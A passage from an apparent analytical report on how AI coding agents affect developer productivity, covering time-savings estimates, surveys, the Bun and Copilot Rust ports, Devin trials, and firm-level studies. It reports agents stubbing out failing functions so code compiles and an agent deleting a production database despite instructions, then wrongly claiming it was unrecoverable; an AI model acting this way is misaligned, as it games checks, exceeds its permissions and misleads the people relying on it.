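The researcher estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. An AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. The researcher told the model to leave out failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. The researcher then divided the model's estimate by the time spent to get a time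 savings factor for each person.

The best estimates ran from 2.1 for one staff member to 11.6 for another, and the next-highest factor was 6.3. The better-known range of about 1.5 to 13 also reflects how much each person's results varied from day to day. The person with the highest factor was unusual in using Claude Code for more than 11 hours on an average active day and in having at least two agents running at once. Everyone else averaged between one and about one and a half agents.

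His most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. In it, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The AI model estimated that this work would have taken a person 13 hours. Without an agent, he might well have compared three or four tools.

The researcher calls these factors a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain, mainly because they include tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI. One staff member went through eight pull requests and found that 3.5 of them were work of this kind. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI.

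The AI model also seems to overestimate how long people need. The researcher compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and the model's were usually longer, typically within a factor of two or three. If a user gave up on a session without complaining, the model tended to count the work as a success. Staff are also faster than a general engineer at the tasks they specialise in. The measure of time spent may add to the error, because it doesn't count half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing.

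The transcripts also don't cover the rest of the job. In the researcher's example, someone spends four hours coding four times as fast with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times.

The bound is "soft" because someone could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though the researcher thinks this is unlikely for these seven. Several of them estimated at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made them, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts.

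### What workers know and what they have to guess

The researcher had to ask workers which pull requests they would have skipped without AI, because the transcripts could not show this. Workers also know what they discussed with chatbots outside the project's records, whether a new tool was useful, and how tiring the work was, most of which telemetry misses.

Developers can be satisfied with an AI tool that saves them little time, so it matters whether a survey asks about satisfaction or time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a study of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied even though it saved them only 30 minutes a week.

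Activity records don't always settle whether workers are right that AI makes them more productive. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) covers 703 repositories over two years at NAV IT, a public-sector organisation in Norway. Staff felt more productive with AI, but activity such as commits and lines of code did not rise significantly. They may have been mistaken, or AI may have helped with work that commits don't record. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and in the logs, the amount AI users typed grew faster than the amount non-users typed. But more typing is weak evidence of productivity, especially when the tool is meant to reduce typing.

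Workers' accounts are less reliable when they have to compare how their work went with how it would have gone otherwise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. Without AI, they expected the same kind of task to take 99 seconds, and it took 94. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), tasks done with AI similarly took almost a minute longer than people predicted. People expected AI to save time on both easy and difficult tasks, but it sped up only the difficult ones.

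In these experiments, people predicted how short tasks outside programming would go. METR's respondents were looking back on a month of work, so they knew how long it had taken and had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. People in the experiments estimated time without AI well, but those tasks took only a minute or two. An engineer who has used agents for seven months may only faintly remember working without them, and someone who has never built a dashboard by hand has no such experience to draw on. The error can go in either direction, since the freelancers underestimated Copilot's benefit.

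Better survey questions would help. METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that well-informed staff would put a reported fourfold productivity gain closer to 1.5-fold. Redwood still considers careful surveys of employees and managers one of the best ways to estimate the gain inside AI companies.

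METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge an employee's output with more detachment. This would partly answer a second Financial Times columnist's objection that people inside a company can't easily see the value of their own work because it depends on what everyone else does. A manager is more likely to know whether anyone opens the dashboard. But a manager who chose to pay for the AI tools may want to believe they were worth the money.

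## Rewrites in days and agents that failed: what single cases show

Trials and surveys average over many people, but many of the best-known stories about AI-assisted programming concern a single project. In some, agents rebuild a huge program in days, and in others an agent destroys a company's data. The stories here are mostly well documented, but it is harder to know what they mean for anyone else.

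### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript code outside a browser, tests it and packages it for release. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig, and in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) he explains how he moved it to another language, Rust, in May 2026. Bun had crashes and memory leaks, partly because Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves at the right moment. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many of the mistakes this leads to.

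The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner had it translated into Rust as literally as possible, so the Zig code showed what each piece of Rust should do. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks per run. The team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on both versions. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project's success.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for errors in it. None of the first draft worked. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really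 running and merged the code on May 14.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the project ran commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished changes. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the replacements stopped within hours. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand and had once ported part of another program, so he was unusually well placed to notice such problems.

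The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, both languages let a programmer assert that something is true. Zig always runs any code inside the assertion, but the Rust version leaves that code out of the program users receive. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users, and more than a million checks had not caught the fault.

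The 11 days also cover only the time up to the merge. On July 8, nearly eight weeks later, ordinary users could still get the Rust version only as a preview. By then the team had done 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic had been using the new version in Claude Code since June. Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that sells the tool he used. He also had a version of the model Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner to ask about the rewrite, US export controls had made Fable unavailable. Outsiders could not then try the same thing on their own programs.

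### GitHub's Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the program that runs GitHub's agents. It calls the AI model, carries out the agent's commands and keeps track of each session. GitHub wanted to build it directly into other software, which was difficult while it depended on Node, a separate program that runs TypeScript code. Toub (2026) led the move to Rust and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*.

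Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual rewrite would need too much temporary code. Toub replaced one component at a time while colleagues continued to add features. The work went into the main program through 128 pull requests. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) adds that the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, ran against the new code throughout. For one part of the runtime, Toub had 15 agent sessions working on separate branches.

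| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days to the merge | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for a year or two |

The two ports are closer in size than the headline figures make them look, because Bun's 535,000 lines are the old code and GitHub's 800,000 are the new. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) is slightly wrong to describe GitHub as migrating 800,000 lines from TypeScript.

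GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this only narrowly true, because teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work. The $120,000 covers only the AI. Engineer's Codex adds roughly three weeks of Toub's time, but not his colleagues' hours.

Jovanović also points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. The project therefore depended heavily on its tests, which cover only what someone thought to check. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss things an old system does that nobody wrote down. The developers in METR's first trial had the same complaint about AI on their own projects.

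### What made the ports suitable

A port should do what the old program does, and anyone can check this by running both. In a new program, somebody has to decide what each feature should do and whether it is needed, and Engineer's Codex argues that this makes new software harder for agents.

In another port, agents translated part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust. The developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. In the account that Willison quotes, the developer says the port produced about 25,000 lines in roughly two weeks, with no regressions, and would have taken him months by hand. Like Sumner and Toub, he knew what the result should look like, and he directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts.

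In METR's first trial, by contrast, AI slowed people down on large, mature projects. Better tools probably explain part of the difference, and so does the kind of task. METR's developers were fixing faults and adding features, so the existing program did not yet do what they wanted. They had to judge for themselves whether the AI's code was good enough, which took part of their time. In a port, developers can rely on tests for much more of that checking.

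A small team can also build a large program with an agent when there is no existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that began with no human-written code. After five months, three engineers directing Codex, which OpenAI sells, had about a million lines and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. But these counts don't measure how useful the program is or how long the same engineers would have taken without Codex.

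Bun had a million checks and its original author in charge, but good tests and an expert to lead the work may be harder to find elsewhere. Microsoft has advertised a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing its old C and C++ code. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post about that goal, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Its particular concern is board members in government and finance who would love to believe this. Many of their systems have few automatic tests, and the programmers who built those systems have left.

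### Devin's month at Answer.AI

In March 2024, the company Cognition introduced Devin, an agent it promoted as a "fully autonomous software engineer". One early video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers.

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report that their research group, Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks. It failed at 14, succeeded at 3, and gave unclear results on the other 3. The early attempts had gone well, including one that moved data from a Notion database into a spreadsheet, but similar tasks then failed, and the team could not predict which would work. In one case, Devin spent more than a day trying to do something that the hosting service did not support.

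Because the team listed its failures along with its successes, this account gives some evidence of how often Devin worked. If the 20 tasks were a random sample, 3 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 36%. The sample wasn't random, but a separate test had similar results. *Testing Devin* (2024), by a developer at Liquid AI, describes giving Devin 10 varied tasks for $212. Devin completed one fully and one partly.

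In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same developer wrote that the company had kept its subscription. He had learned to split up large functions that Devin could not test, and to expect it to do 30% to 50% of a task. So part of the early disappointment came from expecting it to finish the whole task.

Both tests are now old. Sixteen months after Answer.AI published its results, dozens of agents worked on Bun for 11 days, running tests and checking each other's code. Nobody seems to have repeated the 20 tasks with current agents, so we can't say how far the success rate has risen, but 3 in 20 is not a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

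### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it on X. On the ninth day the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. The database contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

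Headlines repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A language model produces such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as its other text, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The practical cause is clearer. The agent could delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep the database used for development separate from the live one, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which people could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These measures limit the damage an agent can do even if its model still makes mistakes.

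More capable models still need such limits. Ten months after the Replit incident, the agents rewriting Bun discarded each other's changes, although only unfinished work on a separate branch was at risk. When their tests later risked overloading the machine, Sumner wrote that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and capped the memory and processing power they could use.

### A developer and a coin

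None of these accounts compares the same kind of work with and without AI. Mike Judge, a programmer with 25 years of experience, tried to make that comparison himself after reading about METR's first trial. For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded the time. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), he reports that AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21%.

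The difference was not statistically significant. Judge calculated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down at all. A rough calculation shows why. On the logarithmic scale that METR used, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

1.96 × *s* × √(2 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks done each way and *s* describes how much task times vary once forecasts are taken into account. The interval from METR's first trial implies that *s* was about 0.62.

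If a developer with equally variable tasks timed two of them each working day for six weeks, 30 with AI and 30 without, an estimate of 21% more time would have an interval from about 11% less to 65% more. The interval would barely exclude zero with about 80 tasks of each kind, which would take 16 weeks in all. The tools may change considerably in that time.

Judge's coin flips still make his result better evidence of AI's effect than a before-and-after impression, but the result covers only one person using the tools of mid-2025. He also argued that if AI made developers much faster, there should have been a large increase in new software. He found none, though later counts of new apps do show a rise.

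### What one case can prove

A single case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't be done or that it is safe. Before May 2026, a sensible engineer could have doubted that agents could port half a million lines in less than two weeks and leave a working program. The Bun port makes that doubt hard to defend. The Replit case shows that a written instruction won't always keep an agent away from live data.

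Neither case shows how common its result is. To learn how often ports succeed, we would need to know how many teams had tried one, including those that gave up. A record of everything an agent attempts on one project comes closer, though it describes only that project. Microsoft tracked GitHub's autonomous agent this way for ten months in the .NET runtime, a project with millions of lines of code.

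A single case also lacks a comparison. If three engineers would have needed a year to do what one engineer did in 11 days, the speedup would be about 100 times. But the three engineer-years are Sumner's estimate, and he says the team would never have spent them. Realistically, it would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. By Cunningham and Whitfill's reasoning, the rewrite was presumably worth more to the team than it cost with AI but less than it would have cost by hand, which leaves a very wide range for its value.

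It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the rewrite itself. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster in Bun's benchmarks, but some of the improvement came from other work done at about the same time, such as better tools for finding memory leaks. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley recalls that Sumner's early habit of jumping into unfamiliar problems led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley created Zig and has a stake in the argument, but if he is right, more careful work in Zig might have removed some of the same bugs. Sumner replies, in effect, that the team had tried one such fix in Zig and did not feel confident enough to merge it.

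### Why the extremes get published

Suppose 1,000 teams give agents a large project. The result is spectacular for 50 teams, disastrous for 50, and a modest gain or loss for the other 900. If half of the teams with extreme results write about them, but only 2% of the rest do, readers will see 50 extreme stories and 18 ordinary ones. Even if every story is accurate, nearly three-quarters of them will describe extreme results, which only a tenth of the projects had.

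The Bun rewrite shows how this can happen. Sumner set out to spend a week testing a new model and did not expect it to succeed. If the tests had kept failing, he could have deleted the branch, and there would probably have been no long article about it. Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in the successes they published, since they sell the tools used. Disasters get attention without any marketing, especially when the person affected is posting about the project every day, as Lemkin was.

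A newcomer can believe both the Bun and Replit accounts, because the agents worked under different conditions. Sumner's agents worked on a separate branch, with a million checks and an expert watching, while Lemkin's agent could reach live data and had much weaker safeguards. A beginner's project may have neither the tests that helped Sumner nor any data worth losing, and neither account helps much in predicting how long that project will take.

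## From code written to software shipped: GitHub developers and 718 firms

The Bun port and the Replit deletion were single events, but two research teams have looked for AI's effect on finished software across many thousands of developers. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub activity, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the internal records of 718 companies. Both found that AI raised the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

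### Matching developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers who started using an AI tool in 2022 or 2025. For several of GitHub's own tools, they used Microsoft's confidential records to see when each person started. For Claude Code, they looked for the first time a developer saved a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for the tool. For Codex, they looked for the recognisable prefix it adds to the names of branches it creates.

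The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had never adopted any of these tools and had been active on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. Among these candidates, they chose the one with the closest number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They then compared the percentage change in each developer's activity from that developer's own average before the adoption date.

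Activity jumps when people first try a tool and then falls back, so the main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
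| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

The paper rounds the last column to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the numbers people usually quote. They are sums of effects on different groups. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers did not follow one group of developers through all three generations of tools.

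The last two rows are also easy to misread. "Projects" are the different repositories a developer committed to in a week, so the 50% means people worked on more projects, not that they finished more. To count releases, the researchers took the projects each developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release that week. Autonomous agents don't publish releases, so they add nothing to that row.

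A release count also doesn't measure how much each release contains. Suppose the budgeting program from the start of this report has one new release a month. If AI triples the number of improvements its developers finish, each release will contain three times as many, but there will still be one a month. The 30% could therefore understate how much more software reached users.

The estimates for coding activity may be out of date, because the data end in March 2026. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's figure. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) reports that a newer version of the GitHub study covers more than 500,000 developers and finds gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects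 and 30% in releases. Pipeline Mag publishes articles written by AI, so these numbers need checking against the paper. If they are right, the estimates for commits and projects have grown, while the estimate for releases has stayed the same.

### Occasional developers and busy ones

The percentages are averages across developers, so someone who writes little code counts as much as someone who writes a lot. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only about 11%, from 101 commits to 112.

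This matters because many people on GitHub write code only occasionally. Among those who adopted agents, the least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week before adoption and the most active quarter averaged about 21. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active group and by 62% in the most active group, which had been making about three-quarters of all the commits.

In a separate check, Demirer and colleagues divided developers into tenths and compared each tenth's extra commits with its previous output. The most active tenth made 12% more commits with interactive agents, while the tenth that had published the most releases published no more than before. A company that employs full-time programmers can probably expect results closer to these than to the averages in the table.

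The release figures also come from a much smaller group. The method divides by each person's earlier average, so it can't include anyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. That leaves about 13% of the adoptions in the analysis of commits. People whose projects publish releases are probably busier than most, and busier developers gained less from AI at every stage. Some of the drop from 180% to 30% may therefore come from this difference in who is counted.

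### Would these developers have become busier anyway?

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and a developer may well try a new tool because a busy project is about to start. To see how large this selection effect could be, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. They detected Docker adoption much as they did for Claude Code, by looking for a particular file.

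Activity jumped sharply when developers adopted either product, but the jump soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro had no clear effect on commits, while developers who had adopted Docker were making 23% more. Some of that 23% may be a real productivity gain, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the error. Subtracting all of it from the 109% for interactive agents still leaves 86%.

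At the other stages, Docker came with 68% more files changed, 22% more pull requests and 12% more releases, all larger gains than those for autocomplete. The paper describes the effects of Docker and GitHub Pro as "much smaller" than those of AI tools at every stage, which is true of interactive agents but not of autocomplete. Interactive agents came with 20% more releases, 8 percentage points above Docker, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error shows that this difference could be due to chance. So there is strong evidence that agents lead people to write more code, but only fairly weak evidence that they lead to more releases.

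Other checks support a real effect on coding. Adopters and their partners had similar trends before adoption, and the autocomplete results broadly match those of the randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. A busy spell that began in March would not explain a rise nine months later.

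The study covers only public code. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the study's method would find 24% of the people who used the company's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private repositories. Among the people it would find, 73% of agent use was public. The results may describe open-source work fairly well, but they leave out most of the code that companies write.

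### More new apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores, where it is possible to see whether anyone uses them.

| Store | New apps a month before agents spread | New apps a month in spring or mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000, after years of decline | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 in 2023 | about 13,000 |
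| SourceForge | a few hundred | no clear increase |

Mike Judge looked for this increase in 2025 and did not find it. Its timing fits the spread of agents, though Chrome extensions had begun to increase in 2024. Developers on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, probably use AI less. But these are totals for whole stores, with no comparison group. Some of the new apps may also exist because people wanted AI products, not because AI made apps easier to write.

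The total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers measured it by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

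The paper goes too far in concluding that the extra apps are not giving people programs that suit them better. Its argument is that such programs would attract at least a small audience. But if the number of new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still grow from 8,400 to 11,200. More people could be finding a niche app they like even though most new apps go unnoticed.

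App use may have stayed flat because the new apps are worse, or because people have limited time for apps and limited ways to discover them. App stores also don't record the tools people build for themselves or their colleagues, so a newcomer who makes an app for their own family can benefit from AI without adding to these download totals. But someone who hopes to sell an app now has far more competitors for about the same amount of attention.

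### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

One explanation for the shrinking gains is that AI speeds up only part of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development. If the share is 30% and AI makes that part three times as fast, a 100-hour job takes 80 hours, which is 1.25 times as fast overall. Even if writing and testing code took no time, the other 70 hours of planning, meetings and review would remain, and the job would go only 1.43 times as fast.

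This calculation assumes that people can spend the 20 hours they save on the rest of the next job, which is not always possible. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior engineer was allowed to approve the junior engineer's code, and looked at it about once a week. The junior engineer could write three times as much code, but the senior engineer would have no more time to read it.

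Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input to production replaces another. When it is near zero, each input is useless without the other, as with left and right shoes. When it is high, a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Here the inputs are the code that arrives at a stage of the work and the human effort available there. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, then

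output multiple = [*w* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *w*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

The elasticity is σ. The weight *w* describes how much output initially depends on code. If *w* is 0.5, 1% more code raises output by about 0.5%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. To see what this means, give code and human effort equal weights and multiply the code by eight. Eight to the power of −3 is 1/512, or about 0.002. Half of that plus half of 1 is about 0.501, and raising 0.501 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26. Eight times the code yields 26% more output. Other elasticities give very different results:

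| Elasticity | Output with 8 times the code | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.78 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 2.37 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, eight times as much code gives almost all the benefit that any amount of code could give. To get more, people would have to do more of the other work, or AI would have to help with it.

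The paper's estimate uses a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 and applies the formula five times, from lines to files, files to commits and so on up to releases. For autocomplete, which came with 228% more lines, the formula predicts about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even with unlimited code, it predicts an increase in releases of less than 10%. Interactive agents came with 20% more releases, about twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues take such differences as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

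The elasticity is much less certain than the arithmetic. The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to fit five measurements of autocomplete, and assumed both were the same at every stage. They call the model "highly stylized" and the evidence suggestive. The formula also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who saves time on coding may spend some of it on review.

The gains from Docker also shrink, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, even though Docker doesn't write code. Gains may shrink this way whenever developers become busier, perhaps because the number of lines can easily jump tenfold in a week while many projects publish releases on a schedule. If so, the estimate of 0.25 partly reflects how these counts respond to any increase in activity, not only how poorly code substitutes for human effort.

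MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* calls human bottlenecks "the culprit" for the gap between code written and software released. That is a reasonable guess, but Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottlenecks from the pattern of gains. They did not measure time spent on review, though Chen and Stratton had data on reviews.

### Inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and finished tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Unlike the GitHub study, it follows companies' private code, and it connects that code to the work each company had planned.

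Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that these firms are comparable because security checks, legal approval and trials of a new tool take much longer in some firms than in others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This is plausible for a delay of a few months, but less convincing for firms that never adopted agents, which may differ in many ways.

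| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Completed issues and larger projects | no significant change | no significant change |

"Assistants" here are autocomplete tools and coding chatbots.

The 30% rise in lines is far smaller than the 741% in the GitHub study. Chen and Stratton measured the change across a whole firm after it adopted agents, including employees who hardly used them. They also studied professional developers, who gained least in the GitHub study.

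The researchers measured finished work by counting issues that teams had marked as resolved in Jira, a program for planning and tracking work. Teams normally do this once the code is in live use. The researchers also counted "epics", whole features or projects made up of many issues. Both counts rose slightly after agents arrived, but the increases could be due to chance. The results rule out a rise in output of more than 12% from agents, but a smaller rise is possible, and a gain of 5% or 10% would still be worth a lot to a large company.

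### What happened to the extra pull requests

Reviews became slower and more demanding. According to Pipeline Mag's account of the August version, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. Reviewers asked for changes to 13% of pull requests before agents and about 25% afterwards. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so longer submissions alone do not explain the extra work.

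A rough calculation with these averages shows how a large rise in pull requests can produce little extra finished work. Before agents, 13 of every 100 pull requests needed changes. Afterwards there were 123 in the same length of time, and about 31 needed changes. The number that needed no changes therefore rose by only 6%, from 87 to about 92. Most of the others were presumably accepted eventually, but only after people had commented on them, fixed them and checked the fixes.

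Pipeline Mag concludes that agents write worse first drafts. That may be right, but reviewers may also have become stricter. The junior engineer's company had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Under a rule like that, reviews would take longer even if the code were as good as before.

Firms responded to the pressure. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, and by March 2026 nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools. But those tools appeared on only 11% of pull requests, so people still did most of the reviewing. Adding reviewers quickly is hard because they need to know the code. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports from a later version of the paper that 83% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code.

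### Employment

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They counted a firm's total workforce as the people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering workforce as the people active in Jellyfish. For agents, the results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment or 13.8% in engineering employment.

The second limit is loose, since a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 10 because of AI without contradicting the result. The data end in March 2026, about a year after agents began to spread, and firms often take longer than that to change how many people they hire. For someone deciding whether to learn programming, the study is evidence against a sudden collapse in jobs at these firms, but it offers little evidence about the next few years or about beginners.

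### Do completed issues measure output?

Issue counts have the same weakness as release counts, since one issue can involve far more work than another. If AI led teams to take on bigger issues, the count could stay flat while output grew. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average prediction did not change, so it is unlikely that bigger issues hid a large gain in output.

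Their check covers the amount of work in an issue, not how well people did it. Jellyfish, writing about an early draft of the paper, suggests that developers may spend the time they save on extra testing, more careful review or cleaning up old code. Users might notice the benefits later, but the number of completed issues would stay the same. Managers may also plan a fixed number of issues for each two-week period, in which case the count would rise slowly even if the team could do more.

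Jellyfish adds that companies may be keeping AI away from their most important features and that it may be too early to see results. Jellyfish sells productivity measurements, so it has an interest in customers believing that gains will come if they look for them. But all of these explanations are plausible, and the last one can be checked as new data arrive.

### The November update

Chen and Stratton revised their paper on November 14, 2026. According to Woodruff, the new version covers 655 firms through August 2026, five months longer than before.

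| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Completed issues | not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significant |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for completed issues is above the limit in the August version. The set of firms has changed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but better tools or more practice with them may have begun to raise output. Anyone who still cites the study as proof that agents produce no extra finished work is relying on older data. Completed issues still increased much less than code did, and pull requests now take 56% longer to get approved.

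Woodruff also reports no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. He had expected reviewers to approve the extra code without checking it carefully, and he takes this result as a sign that they are catching the problems. If so, review is slower partly because reviewers are keeping quality steady. But he points out that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures, and that companies that pay to measure their engineering work may be more careful than most.

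Other data from the same months suggest that unfinished work is piling up. The newsletter article *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) uses CircleCI data on 22 million runs of the automatic checks that teams use to test their code. CircleCI sells such checks. By August 2026, tests were failing less often than at the start of the year and teams were fixing failures sooner, but most teams were not delivering software correspondingly faster. On a typical day, the number of active runs on branches for new features had risen by 40% since the first quarter.

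Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps improving at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341%. The projections differ so much because of one assumption, how much faster people and AI tools will get at checking code. The model is simplified, and five years is a long time in a field where autonomous agents have been widely available for only about 18 months.

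## One company's order to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set a public target of doubling its engineers' productivity with AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers and gave them twelve months to do it, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month. By then, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer. It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

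### How the researchers made the comparison

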